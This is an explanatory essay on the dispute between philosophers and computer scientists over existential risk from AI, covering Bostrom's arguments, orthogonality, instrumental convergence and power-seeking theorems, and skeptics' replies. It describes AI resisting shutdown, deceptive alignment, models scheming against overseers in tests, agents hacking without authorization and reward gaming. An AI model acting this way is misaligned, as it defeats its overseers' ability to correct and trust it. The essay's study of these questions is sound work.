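# Is existential risk from AI a misplaced priority? The dispute between philosophers and computer scientists

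## What the two sides disagree about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The present dispute dates from 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people could cause such an outcome, and that work to prevent it should start long before anyone can build them. Many computer scientists answered that such machines are unrealistic, or so remote that worrying about them takes effort away from problems AI already causes. The two sides have argued ever since, often about different things. The concerned think the risk is substantial, and the skeptical think it is negligible or too remote to matter now.

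### Phoenix, February 2016

The two groups met face to face at the February 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix, Arizona, where Bostrom gave a keynote to an audience made up mostly of computer scientists. According to a TechRepublic report from the conference, *Evolution to AI will be more radical than ape-to-human, says Nick Bostrom* (2016), he said the arrival of superintelligent machines would be a more radical change than the rise of *Homo sapiens*. He also said that nobody could presume such machines would adopt human values, and that a powerful enough robot "might seize control to gain rewards".

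Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, attended Bostrom's talk and wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that no speaker in recent memory had been more controversial. On a panel afterward, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got supportive laughs when he said the talk was blissfully free of data, though he quickly granted that the problem itself made this unavoidable. On Twitter he wrote more bluntly, "We run code while Bostrom runs arguments." Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, then AAAI's president, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the next, and asked what experiments could test the idea.

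Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, objected to the emphasis on risk. He compared it to scientists greeting Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA by talking only about how people might abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point, but added that if progress is that hard to foresee, some current fears will prove unfounded and there must also be dangers nobody has noticed yet. The history of genetics does not settle the matter in Vardi's favor, since geneticists did meet in 1975, some two decades after the discovery, to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman recalls in *Intelligence Explosion* that AAAI used that meeting as the model for its own panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009.

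Accounts of the mood in Phoenix differ a little, and nobody counted how many people held each view. Conitzer saw colleagues complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others urged open-mindedness but did not endorse his ideas, and most, Conitzer assumed, shrugged and went back to work. TechRepublic's reporter talked to many people who thought Bostrom had an important message, and Bostrom said he was "surprised by the acceptance".

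### The terms

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, does not qualify because it could only play Go. Etzioni used Bostrom's wording when he polled AAAI fellows in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 67% expected superintelligence to arrive in more than 25 years.

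Human-level AI is a lower bar. It means AI that can do every task, or nearly every task, as well as people can. One example would be a system that could learn any office job the way a new employee does and perform it equally well. Surveys define human-level AI differently, so a forecast date means little without the definition used.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be one, and so would a regime that people could never remove. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

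Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* retells Bostrom's best-known illustration of an alignment failure, in which a machine is told to make as many paper clips as possible. Its owners want office supplies, but the machine follows the instruction literally and converts everything, including people, into paper clips.

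Some skeptics reject the first of these terms. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extend from animals to people to machines. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will keep improving until they surpass people. Pinker's argument is stronger against the idea of an all-knowing machine than against Bostrom's definition, which requires only that a machine beat people in one field after another and allows it to be better in some fields than in others. But the steady improvement Alexander describes does not by itself show that models will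 surpass the best humans in every field.

### Four questions in one

Arguments about existential risk from AI tend to run four questions together:

- Can researchers build superintelligence with methods now in sight?
- Would AI speed up its own improvement?
- Would such a system escape human direction?
- Does the risk deserve attention now?

In Phoenix, Dietterich's doubt concerned self-improvement and Vardi's concerned attention. Neither objection implies the other, and people on both sides give mixed answers.

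Someone can hope for more humanlike machines and still be unconcerned about existential risk, as Yann LeCun is. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in a lecture in Paris in September 2026 that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, offer no viable path to humanlike intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he also presented an alternative, which he is building and regards as better. Where a language model learns to predict the next words in a sequence, LeCun's design builds an internal representation of its surroundings, with the aim of understanding how the physical world works and anticipating what will happen in it. He also has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

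Bostrom writes in his preface that he is not claiming a breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict its date precisely. Undark cites this passage against critics who stress how far off the technology is. In Phoenix he described the matter as very far away but still wanted people to plan for it. He worried that the machines might arrive in 30 years and that people would start to think about the consequences only then. Evidence that present methods will stall would therefore weaken the case for hurry without refuting Bostrom's argument.

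Self-improvement matters mostly because of speed. If each generation of AI designs a better one in less time, AI could go from human-level to superintelligent too quickly for people to correct mistakes. But superintelligence could also arrive slowly, through ordinary research, and still end badly. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) mocked the picture of AI as "Smartonium", a substance that explodes once enough of it collects in one place. He called this an inaccurate picture of AI's risks, which is a weaker claim than saying there are none. For others, self-improvement accounts for nearly all the risk. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low but fears superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*.

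Whether a superintelligent system would escape human direction depends partly on engineering and partly on what such a system would be like. Someone may expect superintelligence within a decade and still trust engineers to keep it obedient. Several people in the Phoenix audience asked Bostrom why he did not dwell on a world where machines and humans coexist. Bostrom agreed that this would be ideal but declined to make a plan that assumed it. People can also be concerned about the technology without being hostile to it. In the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016), Bostrom opens an interview by stressing AI's extraordinary promise.

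Answering the other three questions does not settle how much attention the risk deserves, because that also depends on values and on what anyone could usefully do. Suppose a person thinks superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of arriving this century, and a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. That person considers both events unlikely but still faces a 2% chance of losing everything. Whether that is negligible depends on how much one values the future and what else the money and talent could achieve. Conversely, a person could expect the worst and still see no point in starting now, if nobody knows what work would be useful. Conitzer reported a similar doubt in 2016 among AI researchers, who did not see how to address superintelligence usefully.

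Progress in AI methods can change researchers' views on whether AI risk deserves attention. The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009 generally felt, according to Selman's summary, that the field's progress called for careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside were too alarmist. About five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, in Selman's view, because machine perception had finally begun to work.

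The most common reason for giving existential risk from AI low priority is that it is remote. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a remark that The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quoted without naming him. The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives another reason in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He concedes that AI raises problems nobody can yet solve, but distinguishes those that people can rationally expect to solve from the rest. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still worry about its other effects. On a panel about automation and employment at the Phoenix conference, Vardi dismissed talk of new jobs for humans as "a vacuous promise", according to TechRepublic's *High-powered panel tackles the big question* (2016).

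### Why the professions reacted differently

In his essay, Conitzer mainly tries to explain his colleagues' reluctance, and he starts with the history of their field. In the 1950s, early programs did things few people had expected, and researchers made extravagant promises. Then methods that had impressed on toy problems failed on larger, messier real ones. AI's reputation sank and funding shrank, an episode researchers call an AI winter, and later the cycle repeated. Researchers who wanted scientific respect learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and many in machine learning stopped calling their work AI. To people who remembered this, a keynote about machines overtaking humanity sounded like the careless talk that had hurt them before.

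They had also seen milestones turn out to mean less than expected. Chess once looked like a great test of machine intelligence. Then programs beat the human champions with special-purpose techniques that were little use for other problems, even Go, and researchers concluded that the hard parts of AI lay elsewhere. So when a program learned to play old Atari games surprisingly well, the public might worry, while specialists assumed that the hard parts still lay elsewhere. Conitzer saw a weakness in this habit, because the Atari results, AlphaGo and the advances in speech and image recognition all drew on deep learning, a single family of techniques, whereas earlier researchers had attacked such problems separately. Most AI researchers had dismissed that line of work until a stubborn few made it succeed.

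The two sides also differ in how far ahead they look. Computer scientists seldom reason decades ahead, and Conitzer considered it humanly impossible to forecast to the end of the century. The same number of years before 2016, Alan Turing had not yet published his 1936 paper, which laid the theoretical foundation of computer science. Researchers win their peers' respect with technical results, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, and they like questions that an experiment can answer. At a workshop in Phoenix, the physicist Max Tegmark asked a panel that included Conitzer whether they would want a virtual assistant to be conscious, other things being equal. Nobody took up the question. Autonomous weapons and unemployment were easier to discuss because they were concrete.

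This is the interpretation of one participant in the dispute, Conitzer, who held a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an organization that Tegmark co-founded and that works to keep AI beneficial. His account of motives is plausible, but a field can avoid a subject to protect its reputation and still be right that the subject is premature. In the history he describes, researchers were overconfident before each AI winter and too pessimistic about deep learning. Those errors are a reason to be very uncertain about how fast AI will advance, and they don't strongly support either side.

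The dispute revived in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Key staff still at the company publicly endorsed his view (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). They followed a summer in which AI tools carried out unauthorized hacks during testing. AI leaders were also saying that systems able to design their own successors were close, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

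Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, repeated the explanation that the two sides come from different disciplines. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people who discuss such threats at AI companies come from the humanities or philosophy and do no engineering. Coxon, however, had spent the previous three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast stock of data.

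## The philosophers' case that superintelligence would be dangerous

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people should expect catastrophe if they build a superintelligent machine before solving some hard problems. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the central thesis in two parts: an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. A default outcome is what happens unless someone prevents it, so the thesis leaves room for a good ending. The reasoning behind it fits into five premises:

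1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent system would not automatically have good goals. This is the orthogonality thesis.
3. Agents with very different final goals would all do better by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This is instrumental convergence.
4. Human values are hard to specify, so designers could easily give a system a goal they did not intend.
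5. The first failure may be irreversible.

None of the five premises depends on an intelligence explosion.

### How the premises fit together

The human brain is the main evidence that superintelligence is possible. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) recounts the philosopher David Chalmers's reasoning that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, nothing in principle stops people from producing it artificially. To show that superintelligence is a coherent idea, Bostrom imagines a being that has the same thoughts as a person but computes a trillion times faster, an example that *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) repeats. Such a being would do more than 30,000 years of human thinking every second. The example leaves open whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

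*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) illustrates the orthogonality thesis with chess computers. Some play badly and some play better than any human, yet all have the same goal. If a programmer reversed the goal, the stronger program would be better at losing. Bostrom argues that a system's skill at finding means to an end does not determine what the end is. People may find this surprising because they belong to a social species, whose members tend to care about loyalty and reputation. An artificial mind need not care about either. The thesis implies only that a superintelligent system's intelligence would not rule out bad goals, not that the system would have them.

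Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with many different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means. Bales and colleagues point out that a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs. A system with the goal of curing a disease or winning an election could use money too. Being shut down would stop a system from achieving any of these goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent for coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Bostrom claims only that convergence holds for a wide range of goals, because there are exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing. Gathering resources is also harmless in an agent that gives enough weight to human welfare, so instrumental convergence is alarming only if some systems lack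 that concern, which the orthogonality thesis allows.

Whether designers would build such a system by accident depends on how hard it is to specify what people want. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described a program they had trained to win a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable measure of success, and it learned to collect points by steering in circles without finishing the race. Russell imagines the same mistake in a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumors, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

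The problem can persist even when the reward is correct. Another program learned to collect apples and pick up shields against monsters, and it kept collecting shields in places without monsters. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when a system learns a goal that works during training but fails elsewhere.

The boat's designers could watch it going in circles, stop the program and change the reward. Bostrom doubts that anyone could do this with a superintelligent system, and writes that we would probably get only one chance. This part of the argument requires the system to have a reason to resist correction, which instrumental convergence would provide, and to be capable enough to succeed. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, except that humanity has the advantage of making the first move.

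Testing might not reveal the danger in time. A system that expects its makers to correct it has a reason to behave well until they deploy it, a possibility called deceptive alignment. Competition between companies and between governments could also lead them to deploy a system they have doubts about. The danger need not come from a single brilliant system. Bales and colleagues note that software is easy to copy, so large numbers of cooperating systems could gain power together, and that people might hand power to AI, for instance by letting it run military drones.

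### What the argument leaves out

The argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, as the disclaimer in Bostrom's preface implies, and he calls it only somewhat likely to arrive this century. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work to start early because they thought the necessary research and coordination would take several decades, as with climate change.

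The worry, as Muehlhauser describes it, is that AI would wipe out humanity without malice, as a side effect of using all available resources for its goal. He quotes his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that an AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also leaves open whether the system would be conscious, since he is interested in what it would do. Bales and colleagues don't even rely on the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, which Pinker rejects. They suggest the word "supercapability" for being very good at the various tasks that help a system gain power. Someone can therefore agree with Pinker about intelligence and still accept every later step of the argument.

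### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The most detailed objections come from other philosophers. Müller and Cannon accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and that people could not control it, and they also accept the orthogonality thesis. But they think the two claims are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case nothing follows from combining them. A machine would need general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

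Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it deals only with its games. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider the wider world. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that works out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why it would never also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a machine with the general intelligence to see so many other relevant facts would not do the same.

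The mathematician Olle Häggström answers that the program could certainly consider the thought that something matters more than winning at Go, but might judge it false. If the program values only winning at Go, then nothing matters more by its own standard. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he compares the thought to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept because it is false.

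Häggström applies the same reasoning to changing goals. Suppose a paper-clip maximizer considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paper clips each would produce, so it will almost always keep the one it has. It might switch if doing so would lead to more paper clips, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paper clip unless it switched, and offered a huge number of them in return.

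Häggström leaves open one way that a superintelligent system might give up a terrible goal. This could happen if moral realists are correct that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, and if understanding such truths is enough to motivate any intelligent agent. Philosophers have disputed the second condition since Hume and Kant. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without examining their own aims. Müller and Cannon's view is also less reassuring than one might expect. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though it might act on them without harming anyone.

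Häggström successfully rebuts the charge that the argument is invalid, because a single notion of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, can serve in both claims. But his defence relies on an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal. People are not like that, as Häggström himself says, and whether AI systems will be is an empirical question.

### How much power would an AI seek?

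Thorstad objects to a different step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often go under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents reach a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

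Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and each claim is much harder to establish than the one before it. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Very few people seek control of the whole world, and most would not enjoy having it.

Concerned philosophers usually try to close this gap by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that it outweighs any harm to people. The boat and shields examples show far less severe misalignment than this, and both involve simple programs.

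Thorstad also put Russell's example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When asked to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving people tumors. This is good evidence that designers no longer have to write down human values as a crude formula, since language models learn a great deal about them from text. It is weaker evidence about how a model will act, because a model can learn what people value and still act otherwise. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which newer models schemed against their overseers.

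Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Leaving out some detail, they define the power that the agent has in state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

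V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with the reward at each further step multiplied by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, leaves only future rewards. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In this sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve whatever goal it turns out to have.

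A small example shows why avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rewards. Suppose an agent that cares about the long run must settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states, and being switched off is best in only two of them. Turner and colleagues prove a general version: if one action leaves open at least as many options as another, it is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards. Shutdown leaves no options, so avoiding it is optimal under most rearrangements. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

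Thorstad accepts the theorems but disputes what follows from them. Power in the theorems' sense is compatible with wanting to save the whales. An agent can also keep its options open without disempowering people, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering them might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where all it can do is count sheep in different ways. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either this gives designers an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. Thorstad sympathizes with the second answer, which also undermines the original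 conclusion about shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection is that the number of rearrangements that favor a behavior does not show how likely that behavior is. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. Training does not shuffle an AI system's values at random either. The objection seriously weakens the theorems as evidence of what AI will probably do, though it does not show that training will produce safe values.

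### Which premises need evidence

Two of the premises are largely conceptual. Philosophers can defend the orthogonality thesis by describing a coherent agent that is both brilliant and indifferent to people, and no experiment is needed to see that resources help with most goals. The claim that superintelligence is possible in principle is nearly as secure, since brains exist. These three claims are also the least informative about what will happen.

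*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses concerned writers of exploiting this difference by defending the modest claim that an intelligent machine could have hostile goals, then proceeding as though they had shown that it probably would. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the related point, which Bales and colleagues endorse in part, that human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain the goals of future systems, so what matters is how those particular goals would work out. This criticism also applies to some skeptical work, such as Gallow's results against instrumental convergence, which assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires.

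The argument also assumes that advanced AI systems will have goals. Carlsmith, a philosopher whose version of the argument is Thorstad's main target, thinks they will, because systems that pursue goals are useful for complex tasks. Designers may build them that way, or goals may emerge in training. Others argue that an advanced agent would have coherent preferences, because incoherent ones can be exploited. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. On this view, an agent that avoids such traps would act as if it were maximizing a consistent measure of value. Bales and the philosopher Elliott Thornley reply that an agent can avoid exploitation without being that kind of maximizer. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant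 kind.

So the case depends mainly on empirical questions about what goals training produces, how strongly systems pursue them, and whether people can detect and correct a bad result. Philosophers can show that a catastrophe is possible and describe what would have to go wrong, but they can't determine how likely it is through philosophy alone.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues approach the probability from the other direction, by asking how humanity might survive. They reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Survival means that one of these is false, and they see four main ways that could happen:

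- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They raise difficulties for each. A technical plateau would have to come early, since millions of merely human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough. A ban would need rivals to cooperate when each gains by defecting. Alignment has to withstand competition between people and AI for scarce resources. Oversight must work almost perfectly for a very long time, because small risks add up. If each year carries an independent 0.1% risk, the total risk over a thousand years is about 63%.

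They estimate the overall risk by multiplying together each safeguard's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows four of their illustrative sets of numbers.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
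| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The authors conclude that the risk is at least 5% unless one is very confident in some of the safeguards. Even someone 80% sure that AI will never become powerful enough to destroy humanity must put the chance of surviving through alignment or oversight, if it does, at 75% or more to keep the total risk at or below 5%. These figures cover the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they are not comparable with forecasts of extinction this century. The inputs are also judgments, and the table shows that reasonable-looking disagreements about them can produce very different totals, which is a reason to distrust any single figure.

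In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc challenges the assumption that powerful systems with conflicting goals would destroy humanity. Nation-states pursue long-term goals and often clash, but that alone is no reason to expect them to wipe everyone out. A father wants some money and power for his children's sake, but more power is not always worth what he would have to give up for it. Like Thorstad, Svarc thinks the argument needs a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence, namely that seeking power even when it means destroying humanity would best serve a wide range of plausible AI goals.

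Cappelen and colleagues concede that the force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. They argue that states restrain one another through deterrence, which works only between roughly comparable powers, so people may be unable to deter a far stronger AI. They also suggest that AI systems that people constantly replace and frustrate would have more reason to fight for their survival than the abstract agent the argument usually assumes.

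Another critic, the philosopher Leonard Dung, points out that the list of safeguards may be incomplete. For example, aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones without people having to detect them. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth possibility and agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, though they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. But it gives an upper bound only if the estimates for the original four safeguards are right. Someone who is too confident in alignment or oversight would get a figure that is too low.

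## The skeptical researchers' case that the worry is unrealistic

Skeptical researchers seldom claim that AI is weak or harmless. Skeptics like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, accept that it can do serious damage but reject the step from there to human extinction. Marcus thinks that many AI risks are real and that some of what Coxon said in September 2026 was true. But when Coxon warned that humanity might be gone in five years, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that nobody needs to worry about that scenario. Some skeptics base their case on the expectation that language models will stall, an argument that applies to only one technique. Their more general arguments would apply to any kind of AI.

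### A history of failed forecasts

AI researchers have often promised too much. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, assumed that people could describe features of human thought precisely enough for a machine to reproduce them. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that this plan did not work out. Today's language models came from neural networks, and their builders never had to discover how people think. Bold predictions have continued. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone who is now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months.

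Warnings about technology also have a poor record. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things that people expected to destroy civilization, none of which has done so. A recent warning is AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) makes fun of the year in its name, which was then about six weeks away, but the killing in the scenario starts in mid-2030.

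These failures justify suspicion of the next prediction that confidently gives a date. They are weaker evidence about whether the predicted event will ever happen, and Palladium grants that people should judge each prediction of doom on its own reasoning. The list is also bound to look reassuring, because nobody would survive to add a correct forecast of extinction.

Experts have also been wrong in the other direction. In a 2016 reply to Etzioni, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is only one case, and experts have surely been right to dismiss many other ideas. But Rutherford knew of no law of physics that ruled out atomic power, only that nobody had found a way to get it. Most skeptics are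 in the same position about superintelligence. The Dartmouth proposal is also an awkward example for them, because machines now meet many of its goals even though its premise about method was wrong.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity that can keep growing

A stronger objection, related to Pinker's point that intelligence is not a single quantity, concerns what intelligence needs to achieve anything. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that a mind's abilities depend on its body, its surroundings and the culture it grows up in, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilization as a whole. On this view, a better brain alone would soon be limited by factors outside the brain.

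The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) illustrates the point with the Manhattan Project. The United States gathered some of the best physicists alive at Los Alamos, but the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the laboratory accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were essential to making the bomb but could not have made it alone. The article also quotes Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, who describe the AI industry's creed as "Scale is all you need".

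Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* makes a related objection to Bostrom's comparison of humanity's position with that of gorillas, which it says depicts helplessness without identifying which abilities would produce it. The comparison moves from being better at a task to being smarter in general, and then to pursuing a future of one's own choosing. Each step needs its own evidence. Chollet has proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, since practice and prior knowledge can make a system look more general than it is. A program could therefore score very well on familiar tasks and still learn unfamiliar ones slowly.

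Alexander's October 2026 answer starts with Pinker's own forecasts, saying that Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 they took part in a debate about whether larger language models would overcome the mistakes of GPT-3, which could fail to add one trophy to two. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling reason to expect this just below human level.

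He then defends the idea that some minds are smarter than others across the board. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarize with a general factor called *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across animal species. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in these skills.

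This is a good answer to the claim that "smarter" means nothing when applied to machines. It does not fully answer Pinker's other point, that a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Navier–Stokes is a problem in mathematics, where a computer can check each step. The Korea Times notes that AI has advanced most in fields like this, which offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer requires trials on patients, which take time however well the system reasons. The need for experiments would slow a superintelligent system down, perhaps by years, but the system could still run them or ask people to.

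The physicists who proposed the atomic bomb had no plutonium plants in 1939, but they got them by persuasion. Szilard helped write a letter about the danger of a German bomb, Albert Einstein signed it, and President Roosevelt's government eventually paid for the rest. The Manhattan Project therefore doesn't show that intelligence without factories is powerless, although it helped that the government wanted what the physicists were offering. An AI would also have to offer something, or hide what it wanted. In the AI 2027 scenario, it does both. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and it turns on people only after they have concluded that it is safe.

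### Safety as repeated repair

Andrew Ng's argument has changed since he compared existential risk from AI to overpopulation on Mars. At a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, he relied less on the remoteness of the risk than on the way engineers make any machine safe. He said that nobody can control airplanes perfectly, but that engineers have learned to control them "pretty well" by finding problems, fixing them and starting again (NDTV Profit, 2026). He believes AI is partway through the same process. He also rejects talk of AI as having a will of its own. Ng wants people to hold the humans who direct an AI system responsible for what it does, just as they would blame a person who dents a wall with a hammer and not the hammer.

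LeCun takes the same comparison further. He told reporters in Seoul on October 12 that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule over people. Forlini quotes him as calling the security failures of summer 2026 "totally preventable", because the companies had designed the enclosures for their AI agents badly.

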